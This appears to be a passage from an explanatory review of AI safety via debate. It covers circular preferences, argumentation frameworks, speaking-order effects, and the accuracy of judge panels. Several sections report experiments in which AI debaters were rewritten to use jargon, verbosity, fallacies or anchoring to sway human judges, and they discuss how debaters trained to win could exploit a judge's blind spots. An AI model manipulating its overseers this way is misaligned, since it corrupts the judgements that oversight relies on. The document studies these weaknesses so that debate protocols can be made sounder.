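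The most recent work supports a real but limited effect. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simple version of the rule that adds up advantages. It has two numbers, a₀ and a₁, and the log-odds of choosing the bigger prize are

a₀ + a₁d,

where d is the number of steps between the gambles. If this line crosses zero between one step and four, the person's majority choices are circular. In seven data sets, including Tversky's, about a third of the participants had cycles that either this model or a threshold-like version of it explained well. They included four of the 18 students whom Regenwetter and colleagues had counted as compatible with transitive preferences.

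Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared this model with the threshold rule. For Tversky's first participant, they estimated a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. With these values, the model predicts that the participant will choose the bigger prize 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time at one, two, three and four steps, which is close to the actual figures. These percentages fall gradually, whereas a threshold would produce a sudden switch. Of the six participants whose preferences formed cycles, the gradual model described five better and the threshold rule described one better.

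Two careful analyses of the same participant's choices seem to disagree. Regenwetter and colleagues' test doesn't reject a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34). But when Ranyard and colleagues compared that mixture with a model that allows any probabilities, the data favoured the unrestricted model by about ten to one. Both results can hold, because a mixture of rankings could have produced these choices without being a good explanation of them.

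In four replications, similar comparisons gave strong evidence against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter of the participants, some of whom the experimenters had selected for cyclic choices. So even when researchers design the options to provoke cycles, most people don't show clear ones.

The collections of arguments described earlier were not built to provoke cycles, and nobody appears to have built one that was. Tversky warned that researchers are unlikely to find consistent cycles unless they have a theory to guide their choice of options. The applicant experiment suggests that researchers could do better by first estimating how large a gap in evidence must be to affect a judge's verdict, and then writing arguments whose evidence differs by slightly less.

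### Arguments that refute each other in a circle

Gambles and applicants keep the same qualities whatever they are compared with. An argument may win only because of what it answers. Suppose three historians disagree about the day a ship left port, and each relies on a different document:

- **A:** The ship left on Monday, according to the harbour log. The log also shows that the customs clerk was away that week, so the customs book is unreliable.
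- **B:** The ship left on Tuesday, according to the customs book. The book also shows that the captain bought the diary months later, so its entries were not made at the time.
- **C:** The ship left on Wednesday, according to the captain's diary. The diary also describes the harbour master backdating entries in the log.

A judge who hears A and B should prefer A, because A gives a reason to distrust B and B raises no objection to A. For the same reason, the judge should prefer B to C and C to A. The judge hasn't made a mistake or changed standards between comparisons.

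*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides a standard way to describe such cases. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Any list is allowed, so two arguments can attack each other, several can attack in a circle, and an argument can attack itself.

Attacks between arguments needn't behave like a ranking, even when they don't form a circle. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. But if A attacks B and B attacks C, A may be C's best defence. Dung gives the example of a man and a woman from countries at war. The man says that talks are impossible because her government doesn't recognise his. She replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. He answers that hers is a terrorist government. This answer defends his first argument by attacking her reply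 to it.

Dung asks which sets of arguments a reasonable person could accept together, rather than which argument ranks highest. No argument in the set may attack another, and the set must contain an answer to every attack from outside. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin make the same point about single claims. Whether to accept a claim depends on its counterarguments, and on the counterarguments to those.

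In the ship example, no set of one or more arguments passes this test. To accept the case for Monday, the judge needs an answer to the claim in the diary that the harbour master backdated the log. Only the customs book provides one, and the case for Monday attacks the customs book. The same problem arises for Tuesday and Wednesday. A judge who heard all three arguments should therefore accept none of them, although each won one of its two comparisons.

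A circle of four arguments can instead leave a judge with two consistent positions. In a debate with two possible answers, suppose P attacks X, X attacks Q, Q attacks Y and Y attacks P, where P and Q support one answer and X and Y the other. A judge can consistently accept P and Q, since P counters X and Q counters Y, or accept X and Y for the same kind of reason. Dung's simplest example has the same structure. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. A bold reasoner may accept either argument, but a sceptical one accepts neither.

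Whether such a cycle is the judge's error depends on what the judge was asked. If the question was which argument survives the exchange, all three ship verdicts are correct, and the cycle comes from how the arguments fare against each other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A judge asked which argument is stronger in general would be wrong to infer that from a single exchange.

### Is it irrational to have circular preferences?

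The classic argument against circular preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts out owning C. They would pay a little each time to exchange C for B, B for A, and A for C. They would then own C again but have less money.

Tversky points out that if an employer with circular preferences compares applicants in pairs until one is left, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. The same is true of a judge comparing three arguments. The argument left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever arranges the comparisons can choose the winner. If the judge compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the judge compares B with C first, B wins and then loses to A.

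Tversky accepted that the money pump was a strong argument but doubted that the participants were necessarily irrational. Weighing everything about two complicated options is hard, and people may do it badly. A shortcut that ignores small differences may serve them better on the whole, even if it sometimes leads to a cycle. And in ordinary life, a person who has rejected one option for a second, and the second for a third, seldom has to compare the third with the first.

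This defends the shortcut well, but not the cycle itself. Most of Tversky's participants said that preferences should be transitive, and Tversky cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people shown their own cycles tended to correct them. They seem to have seen the cycle as a side effect of the shortcut, not something they wanted. The judge in the ship example doesn't need this defence, because that judge has no fixed preference for one argument over another, only a view about who won each exchange.

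### When one answer is true

Circular verdicts about truth can show that a judge has made a mistake, which circular tastes in cars don't. Suppose A, B and C support different answers and only A's is true. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the first verdict is right and the last is wrong. The verdict between B and C is neither, because both answers are false. A judge who always picks the true answer when it is available can't produce this cycle.

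A careful judge could still produce a cycle among false answers. If a question has four options, the judge might pick the true one whenever it appears, but prefer A to B, B to C and C to A among the other three. The cycle wouldn't stop the judge from finding the truth, though no ranking of all four answers would fit the verdicts.

A cycle is more serious when there are only two possible answers. Suppose P and Q argue for one answer and X and Y for the other, and the judge prefers P to X, X to Q, Q to Y and Y to P. Each answer wins two of the four debates, so the judge is wrong in two of them whichever answer is true.

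A judge can still reason well and produce a cycle about truth. The judge in the ship example saw different documents each time, and it can be reasonable to think Monday more likely than Tuesday on one pair of documents and Wednesday more likely than Monday on another. But once the judge has seen all three documents, each day should have a single probability. Numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so a judge who still thinks Monday likelier than Tuesday, Tuesday likelier than Wednesday, and Wednesday likelier than Monday has made a mistake.

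Counting how many criteria each side wins, and ignoring small differences, can still help a judge find the truth. If logic, evidence and clarity each independently favour the true side 70% of the time, a judge who picks the side that wins at least two of the three will be right 78% of the time. The judge might do slightly better by considering the size of each lead, but only if they estimate those leads well.

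Tversky qualified this kind of defence by noting that people who rely on a shortcut assume that the world is "not designed to take advantage" of it. The gambles in the experiment were designed to take advantage of it, and debaters who gain by winning have an incentive to do the same. If a debater knew that a judge ignored small differences in the strength of evidence, they could keep the difference just below the judge's threshold and win by being clearer.

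## Does speaking first or last change the verdict?

A debater may be able to exploit a judge's weakness for a certain style or tendency to favour whoever speaks first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested for both in an experiment with 369 people. Rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, and 61% of judges picked the side that spoke first. The speaking-order result is hard to interpret because each story used only one speaking order.

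### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

The debates were about four short detective stories from a puzzle website where readers vote on who did it. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom the website's readers had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

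Judges saw the debate but not the story. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The sides took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first and had the last word.

The researchers generated one plain debate for each story, then had one side's arguments rewritten to use one of four tricks:

- **Anchoring:** organise later arguments around facts from the opening statement.
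- **Verbosity:** use more words and add an extra supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** use legal, forensic or technical terms that add nothing.
- **Fallacies:** rely on faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.

Each trick appeared in two versions on each side of each story, which made 64 manipulated debates. There were also four plain ones. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the culprit.

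The first speaker won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used a trick and 49.7% when its opponent did. The average shift is half that difference, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and showed it to people only if at least one AI judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The opponent also had no chance to expose the trick, because the researchers changed only the manipulated side's turns and left the opponent's as they were in the plain debate. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent will point out empty jargon or a false dilemma, and this experiment doesn't test whether that helps. But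 debaters trained to win might find better tricks than these, which the researchers didn't tailor to individual judges.

Only about 30% of judges correctly named the side that used a trick. These judges picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were no more accurate (52% against 51%). This is unsurprising because the truthful side used tricks as often as the other side, so distrusting whichever side used one would be a mistake about half the time. Suspicion was also a poor sign that a trick had been used, since 49% of judges who read a debate without tricks also reported noticing bias.

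Overall, judges picked the right side in 190 of 369 debates, or 51%. That is barely better than guessing and lower than the 58% to 88% accuracy in the experiments described earlier. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

The researchers analysed the explanations of 242 judges. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this gap comes from the necklace story, where the figures were 85% and 25%. In a story about a missing quarterback, the judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others (63% against 76%).

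### An advantage for the first speaker

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where they were right 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

We can compare the influence of order and truth by adding a *position term* to the Bradley–Terry model. Let π be the advantage of speaking first and τ the advantage of being right, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning). The log-odds that the first speaker wins are then

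- π + τ if the first speaker is right
- π − τ if the first speaker is wrong.

The first speaker wins 63% of the time (log-odds 0.53) when the truthful side goes first and 59% of the time (log-odds 0.36) when the truthful side goes second. The position term is the average of these two log-odds, and the truth term is half their difference.

| Debates | Accuracy, truthful side first | Accuracy, truthful side second | Position (π) | Truth (τ) |
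|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 41% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Plain only | 75% | 32% | 0.93 | 0.17 |

A position term of 0.45 alone would give the first speaker 61% of the verdicts, and a truth term of 0.08 alone would give the truthful side 52%. If the verdicts are independent, each estimate for the full set has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the truth term might be zero. The model fits perfectly only because it has two unknowns and two percentages to match, so the fit is no evidence that speaking order caused the gap.

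### One speaking order per story

Liu and colleagues' list of all 68 debates shows that the speaking order never changed within a story. The truthful side, which accused the culprit, spoke first in every version of the quarterback and necklace stories, and second in every version of two stories about a stolen briefcase and a stolen trophy. They argue that this split separates order from truth, but it also means that the 63% and 41% come from different pairs of stories.

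The first speaker in a given story always accused the same suspect, so the effect of speaking first is hard to separate from how guilty that suspect looked. Let π be the advantage of speaking first, and let s be how much guiltier that suspect looks than the other one, regardless of who speaks first. The log-odds that the first speaker wins are then π + s. In the briefcase story, the first speaker accused an innocent train porter and won 71% of the time, so π + s is about 0.90. Speaking first might account for all of that, or the porter might have looked guilty. Each story adds one equation but also a new unknown s, so four stories can't determine π unless we assume that the values of s average to zero.

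The researchers' significance test (p < 0.001) treats the 369 verdicts as independent, but the evidence on order comes from only four stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, the first speaker came out ahead in three of the four stories. If order had no effect and the guiltier-looking suspect was equally likely to speak first or second, the first speaker would come out ahead in at least three stories 31% of the time.

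Website readers read the full stories, and the six AI judges read the same debates as people did. Their choices give some idea of how guilty each suspect looked. The table shows how often each group chose the first speaker's suspect.

| Story | First speaker accused | People judging the debate | Website readers | AI judges, plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | the culprit | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
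| Necklace | the culprit | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Briefcase | an innocent suspect | 71% | 42% | 3 of 6 |
| Trophy | an innocent suspect | 49% | 14% | 1 of 6 |

The figures for debate judges cover the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed. The figures for website readers are shares of the guilty votes cast for either of the two suspects.

On average, the first speaker's suspect received 48% of the website readers' votes but 64% of the debate judges' verdicts. This supports an order effect, because the suspects accused first did not look guiltier to people who had read the stories. The comparison is imperfect because the readers had every clue, while the judges had only what the debaters mentioned.

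Unlike the human judges, the AI judges tended to favour the second speaker. They picked the first speaker in 9 of their 24 verdicts on plain debates and in 40% of their verdicts on all 68 debates. The same calculation as before gives them a position term of about −0.42, which is nearly the same size as the human figure but has the opposite sign. If the first speakers had better cases, we would expect AI judges to favour them too, unless AI judges are biased towards the second speaker.

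Running each story in both orders would settle the question. If the side accusing the innocent porter spoke second instead of first and still won 71% of the time, the porter looked guilty and order made no difference. If its win rate fell to 29%, order explained the whole result. A win rate of 50% would mean that order and the porter's apparent guilt mattered equally. The researchers would need several debates in each order, because the arguments would also change from one debate to the next.

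### Why the last argument might count for more

Research on how people revise their beliefs often finds a *recency effect*, in which the last piece of evidence has the most influence. The opposite pattern, an advantage for the first piece, is a *primacy effect*. Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 *belief-adjustment model* explains how a recency effect can arise. In the model, a person starts with some degree of belief and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence.

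*Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* gives the model as two equations. Let Sₖ be the belief after the k-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, s(xₖ) the value of that evidence, and R the reference point that separates evidence for the claim from evidence against it. If the evidence counts against the claim, so that s(xₖ) ≤ R, then

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + α Sₖ₋₁ [s(xₖ) − R]

If it counts in favour, then

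Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + β (1 − Sₖ₋₁) [s(xₖ) − R]

α measures how sensitive the person is to evidence against the claim, and β measures how sensitive they are to evidence for it. The size of each adjustment also depends on the current belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a stronger belief loses more from negative information and gains less from positive information. They call this a contrast or surprise effect.

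Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears two equally strong arguments, one for a claim (+0.6) and one against it (−0.6). Let α = β = 1 and R = 0.

- **"For" first:** the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
- **"Against" first:** the belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The side that speaks last wins because its argument has more effect on the judge's belief. The first argument has already moved that belief away from the second side's position, so the second argument can move it further.

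With these settings, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the arguments' strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the judge believed at the start. Order therefore matters most when both sides argue well, and makes no difference when both arguments favour the same side. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested such predictions. People showed recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the pieces of evidence were further apart in value. The effects remained after training.

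Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency, meaning the last item has more influence, when people update their belief after each item. If people read a short series of simple items and form a single opinion at the end, it predicts that the first item will act as an anchor and have more influence. When the items are complicated, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update step by step even if nobody asks for an opinion until the end, so the last item should again have more influence.

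An early opinion can also affect how a judge treats later evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes how early information can direct attention and produce tunnel vision. It cites a study in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. Judges who decide on a culprit after the first accusation would favour the first speaker, even if the second gave an equally good answer.

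### Delays and mock juries

Timing can also determine which side benefits. In 1959 Miller and Campbell gave students a condensed transcript of a civil trial, with the plaintiff's material in one block and the defendant's in another. They varied the order of the blocks, the time between them and how long the students waited before giving an opinion.

| Between the two sides | Before giving an opinion | Side with the advantage |
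|---|---|---|
| No delay | No delay | Neither |
| No delay | One week | First |
| One week | No delay | Last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Forgetting explains the last side's advantage. After a week, the students had forgotten much of the first block, while the second was still fresh. When they read both blocks together and gave an opinion a week later, they had time to forget both, and the first block kept an advantage.

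Mock-jury studies often find recency effects, but these can be small. In 2002 McKenzie and colleagues asked people to imagine being jurors and rate their confidence that a defendant was guilty. Average confidence was 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence, and 0.75 when the prosecution came last. The belief-adjustment model also predicts a small gap because one argument is weak. For example, it predicts a gap of 0.03 for a prosecution strength of 0.6 and a defence strength of 0.05.

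Order can affect experts too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes a study in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw laboratory results or examination findings first, even though they always received both.

In the detective debates, judges read both sides in one sitting and gave one verdict at the end. Based on the trial experiment, we would expect little or no order effect with this format. The belief-adjustment model predicts an advantage for the last speaker if judges revised their opinion after each turn, and for the first speaker if they treated the debate as a few simple points and formed an opinion at the end. Asking judges for a probability after every turn, as Michael and colleagues did, would show how their beliefs moved, but it might also change the result by encouraging them to update step by step.

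### AI judges and the second speaker

Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debates in their study with human judges because of an earlier experiment with an AI judge. That experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four AI models debated each other in pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

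Each of the six pairs held 290 sequential debates, in which the second debater could see what the first had just written. If order made no difference, the second debater would have won about 145 of them. It won far more than that in every pair except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers concluded that the AI judge was biased towards the second debater, but the choice of sides may explain part of the result. The first debater chose a side, and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and the models often switched sides to suit that judge. The AI judge that decided the debates had no such views and had instructions to be objective, so the first debaters may often have chosen the less convincing side. Having the models take turns going first doesn't solve the problem, because whichever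 model went first also chose the side.

The side a model argued clearly mattered. Different models debated each question 12 times in the sequential format, and the AI judge favoured the same side about 86% of the time on average. As in the detective debates, we can't separate the effect of speaking order from the strength of the side.

The format also changed part of the debaters' ranking. o3 ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats, but Gemini 2.0 Flash finished just ahead of GPT-4o in the sequential debates and well behind it in the simultaneous ones.

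The researchers had measured each model's own view beforehand, so they also compared arguments for that view with arguments against it. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it mostly rated those against the debating model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. A simpler explanation is that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have shared the debaters' moral views and voted for the positions it already favoured. The tasks also differed, as one AI judge decided which position was right and another rated the quality of single arguments. The results still show that ranking arguments by rated quality may not predict which ones win debates.

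### Groups of AI agents without a judge

"Debate" also describes groups of AI agents that discuss a question and then vote on the answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied groups of one stronger and two weaker models answering multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and could change their answers. There was no judge, and the majority in the last round decided the group's answer.

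When the stronger and weaker models disagreed answering alone and the group chose one of their two answers, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points.

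These results show how much agents influence each other, not how a judge responds to speaking order. The first agent in a group can change what the others believe and say. In a debate before a judge, both sides have to keep defending their assigned answers, so the first speaker can't win by persuading its opponent.

Xu and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Zhang and colleagues, that is closer to a judge's task. Its agents read answers that others had written independently, and the answers placed later had more influence. Early influence can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral AI agent. The first speaker's politics shifted the opening rounds, but by the closing remarks the agents' attitudes were usually similar whether a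 partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

### How order alone can make a cycle

A preference for the first argument, such as always picking it regardless of what it says, can make a judge's choices look circular or perfectly consistent, depending on how the experimenter arranges the pairs.

| Order in each pair | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–A | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Cycle |
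| A–B, B–C, A–C | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | Ranking A, B, C |
| B–A, C–B, C–A | B beats A, C beats B, C beats A | Ranking C, B, A |

If a judge decides only by speaking order and the experimenter always shows the pairs in alphabetical order, the judge's coefficient of consistence is 1 and every repeat gives the same verdicts. The judge would pass a test of transitivity without reading the arguments. If the experimenter randomizes the order of each pair, a quarter of the triads will be circular on average, the same share as for coin flips.

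Most judges would have a weaker bias than this. The judge in the earlier example has a fixed ranking, picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, and produces circular triads 15% of the time. Suppose this judge also favours the first argument and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. With a position term of 0.45, the estimate from all the detective debates, the rate rises only to 17%. With 0.93, the estimate from the plain ones, it rises to 25%.

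Repeating the comparisons in the same order won't remove such cycles. With a position term of 0.45, C will usually beat A when C comes first, unless A would win at least 61% of comparisons without an order effect. If A is only slightly better than B and B only slightly better than C, the judge will usually pick A over B, B over C and C over A. The researcher would see a stable circular preference, even though the judge has an ordinary ranking and a bias towards whichever argument comes first.

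### What swapping and simultaneous turns remove

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. The judge who always picks the first argument then picks each argument once per pair, so all three pairs are tied and the cycle disappears.

Swapping the order also recovers the right ranking when a judge has one but leans towards the first argument. Suppose A would beat B 70% of the time without this bias, and the position term is 0.45. A then wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, or about 69% on average. However strong the bias, the better argument wins more than half of the combined verdicts, as long as the bias is the same in both orders. But with a position term of 3, A would win only about 54% of them, so the experimenter would need many more verdicts to detect the difference.

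Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of replying last within a round. Judges may still favour the side they read first, but the experimenter can swap the order of the two turns without changing their text. Carro and colleagues did this in their simultaneous debates and obtained 24 verdicts on each question from 12 debates.

Swapping the order of speakers doesn't work when they take turns, because what the second speaker says depends on what the first said. In the vacation debate, Bob's point about the expedited passport makes sense only after Alice's objection. An experimenter can run a new debate in which Bob's side goes first, but the debaters will write different arguments, and a change in the verdict might come from those arguments instead of the order.

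The second speaker can have an advantage even when the judge is unbiased. If Bob makes a strong point in the last turn, a careful judge may be right to side with him based on the transcript. The fault is then in the format, which gave Alice no chance to reply, and swapping the reading order doesn't fix that. Simultaneous turns put both sides in the same position, though neither can answer what the other says in the final round.

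The handicap that Irving and colleagues suggested would mean subtracting the position term from the first speaker's log-odds. Developers would first need to know the term's size and direction for the judges they use. In the detective debates, the estimated term was 0.45 for human judges and −0.42 for AI judges, so a correction based on the AI judges would have further helped the first speaker, whom the human judges already favoured.

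## Does a panel of judges rank more consistently than one judge?

A panel's majority verdicts contain fewer accidental cycles than a single judge's, because the other members usually outvote one member's mistake. But if the members rank the arguments differently, their majority verdicts can form a cycle even when each member is perfectly consistent. The evidence from debate covers only accuracy. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, majority votes of three judges were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for single judges. No panel compared three arguments in pairs.

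### Three consistent judges and a circular panel

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that majority votes can form a circle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. The earlier example of a judge who counts criteria becomes Condorcet's if each criterion belongs to a different judge. The judge who cares only about logic ranks the arguments A, B, C, the one who cares only about evidence ranks them B, C, A, and the one who cares only about clarity ranks them C, A, B. The panel then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Its coefficient of consistence is 0, although each judge's is 1.

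Adding judges can make cycles more common. Suppose that a third of all possible judges hold each of these rankings, no judge makes careless errors, and we draw a panel at random. A panel of three produces a cycle 22% of the time, a panel of nine 57% of the time, and a panel of 99 almost always. Larger panels therefore produce more cycles from disagreement, but fewer from carelessness (which fell from 15% of triads with one judge to 5% with five in the earlier example).

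An even split between these three rankings is the worst case. If judges' rankings were unrelated to each other, a panel of three would produce a cycle 5.6% of the time and a very large panel about 8.8%. In the argument collections described earlier, 3.8% and 1% of triads were circular in the pooled verdicts. Coin flips would give 25%, but individually consistent readers whose rankings were unrelated could give as little as 8.8% if the same people judged all three pairs. The low rates are therefore weaker evidence of a shared ordering than a comparison with 25% suggests.

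Even when judges disagree, their majority preferences among arguments A, B and C can't form a cycle if the panel has an odd number of members and none of them ranks B last. Suppose majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one member, so at least one judge would prefer both C to A and A to B. That judge would rank B last, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out the reverse cycle.

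Prior belief alone can't produce a cycle either, if it works like the bonus in the earlier example about masks. Suppose all the judges see the same strengths in the arguments but add different bonuses for the side they favour, and we order them from the strongest supporter of masks to the strongest opponent. On any pair of arguments, everyone on one side of the middle judge agrees with that judge, so the middle judge is always in the majority and the panel's verdicts match that judge's ranking. A cycle requires judges to differ in more than one way, for example by caring about different criteria.

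### Accepting the parts and rejecting the whole

A panel can also contradict itself by voting separately on the parts of one question. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a summary of work by the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List, gives a legal example. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, he did if (a) the contract forbade a certain action and (b) he took that action.

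| | (a) Forbidden? | (b) Did it? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when every judge reasons correctly, the majority can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that any voting rule will lead some panel of consistent judges to inconsistent conclusions if the rule gives all judges equal influence and settles every claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim.

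This matters for debate because many newer protocols are recursive. The debaters split a claim into subclaims, split those again, and ask people about only a few of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes this process as a tree with human judgements at the ends of the branches. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Alice breaks her claim into parts, and if the claim is wrong, Bob can efficiently find a flawed part to show the human judge.

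If the panel in the table replaces that judge and Alice claims that the defendant broke the contract, two of the three members think she is wrong. But Bob has to contest either (a) or (b), and he would lose the vote on either one. If the panel voted on the whole claim, Bob would win. A single judge with consistent beliefs would give the same answer either way, so this inconsistency comes from using a panel.

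Voting on the parts may still be more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each part 80% of the time, independently. If both parts are true, three judges reach the right conclusion 80% of the time if they vote on the parts and 70% of the time if they vote on the conclusion. The ten-point gap comes entirely from cases like the one in the table. If one part is false, voting on the conclusion is slightly better, at 93% against 91%. A developer who worries most about accepting false claims might prefer to ask about the conclusion, although people may find a long argument too hard to judge as a whole.

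Panels also make it harder for a dishonest debater to find a judging error to exploit. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on ten true subclaims, and a judge is right about each with probability 0.9. A single judge is wrong about at least one of them 65% of the time, which gives Bob, her dishonest opponent, a subclaim to attack. With a majority vote of three such judges, this falls to 25%. Both figures assume independent errors.

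### Majorities of three in a debate experiment

Carro and colleagues collected verdicts from 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten narrower questions, each with one true and one false answer. Each answer fitted a more general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should doubt that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s.

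Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers in three simultaneous rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers made a second version of each debate with the order of the arguments swapped. They also kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Each person chose an answer, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 both times.

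Carro and colleagues studied voting with simulated panels. After the experiments, they sorted people who had read the same debate in three of them into 72 groups of three. They calculated each group's majority verdict and a second verdict that weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. With weighting, one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 40% and 45% confident.

Two other conditions added a real discussion after the debate. In the first, two to four people talked in a chat room with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes. In the second, a single person exchanged short messages with two AI models, each assigned to a different answer.

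| Condition | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

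In the single-judge debates, 19 of the 92 people corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because the margin of error with 92 people is about ten points. In the consultancies, 16 of the 80 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

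Both kinds of voting also improved significantly (p = 0.028), and both gained 19.4 points, more than the single judges' 16.3. But majority voting exaggerates changes that cross 50%. A majority of three is right 37% of the time if each judge is right 41.3% of the time, and 61% if each is right 57.6% of the time. A 16-point gain for single judges therefore becomes a 24-point gain for panels, even if the debate has the same effect on each person.

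The final accuracies are a fairer comparison, and they differ little. People in the discussion condition were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate but before discussing it, about the same as the majorities of three. With confidence weighting, 47 of 72 groups were right (65.3%), compared with 45 (62.5%) under simple majority voting. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points.

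Discussion among people barely changed their accuracy. Six of the 127 corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with AI models moved three more people to the right answer than away from it, which could easily be chance.

Verdicts given with more confidence after a debate were more often correct. Accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts, 74.0% for those with confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the higher threshold, so a developer who used only those would have to discard most of the verdicts. People were right about 56% of the time on the rest. People who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain about four points more from it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

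A panel's accuracy depended heavily on what its members believed before the debate. Panels in which most members began with the true general belief were right 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% for panels in which most began with the false one. If two panels with opposite majorities judged the same question and their errors were otherwise unrelated, they would agree only 44% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

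The experiment also shows that individuals can contradict themselves, as panels can. Before the debate, people's answers to the narrower questions matched their own general beliefs only 67% of the time. A mismatch isn't always a strict contradiction, but many people evidently didn't check that their answers to related questions were consistent. A single judge may therefore also accept the parts of a claim and reject the whole.

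### How much should extra votes help?

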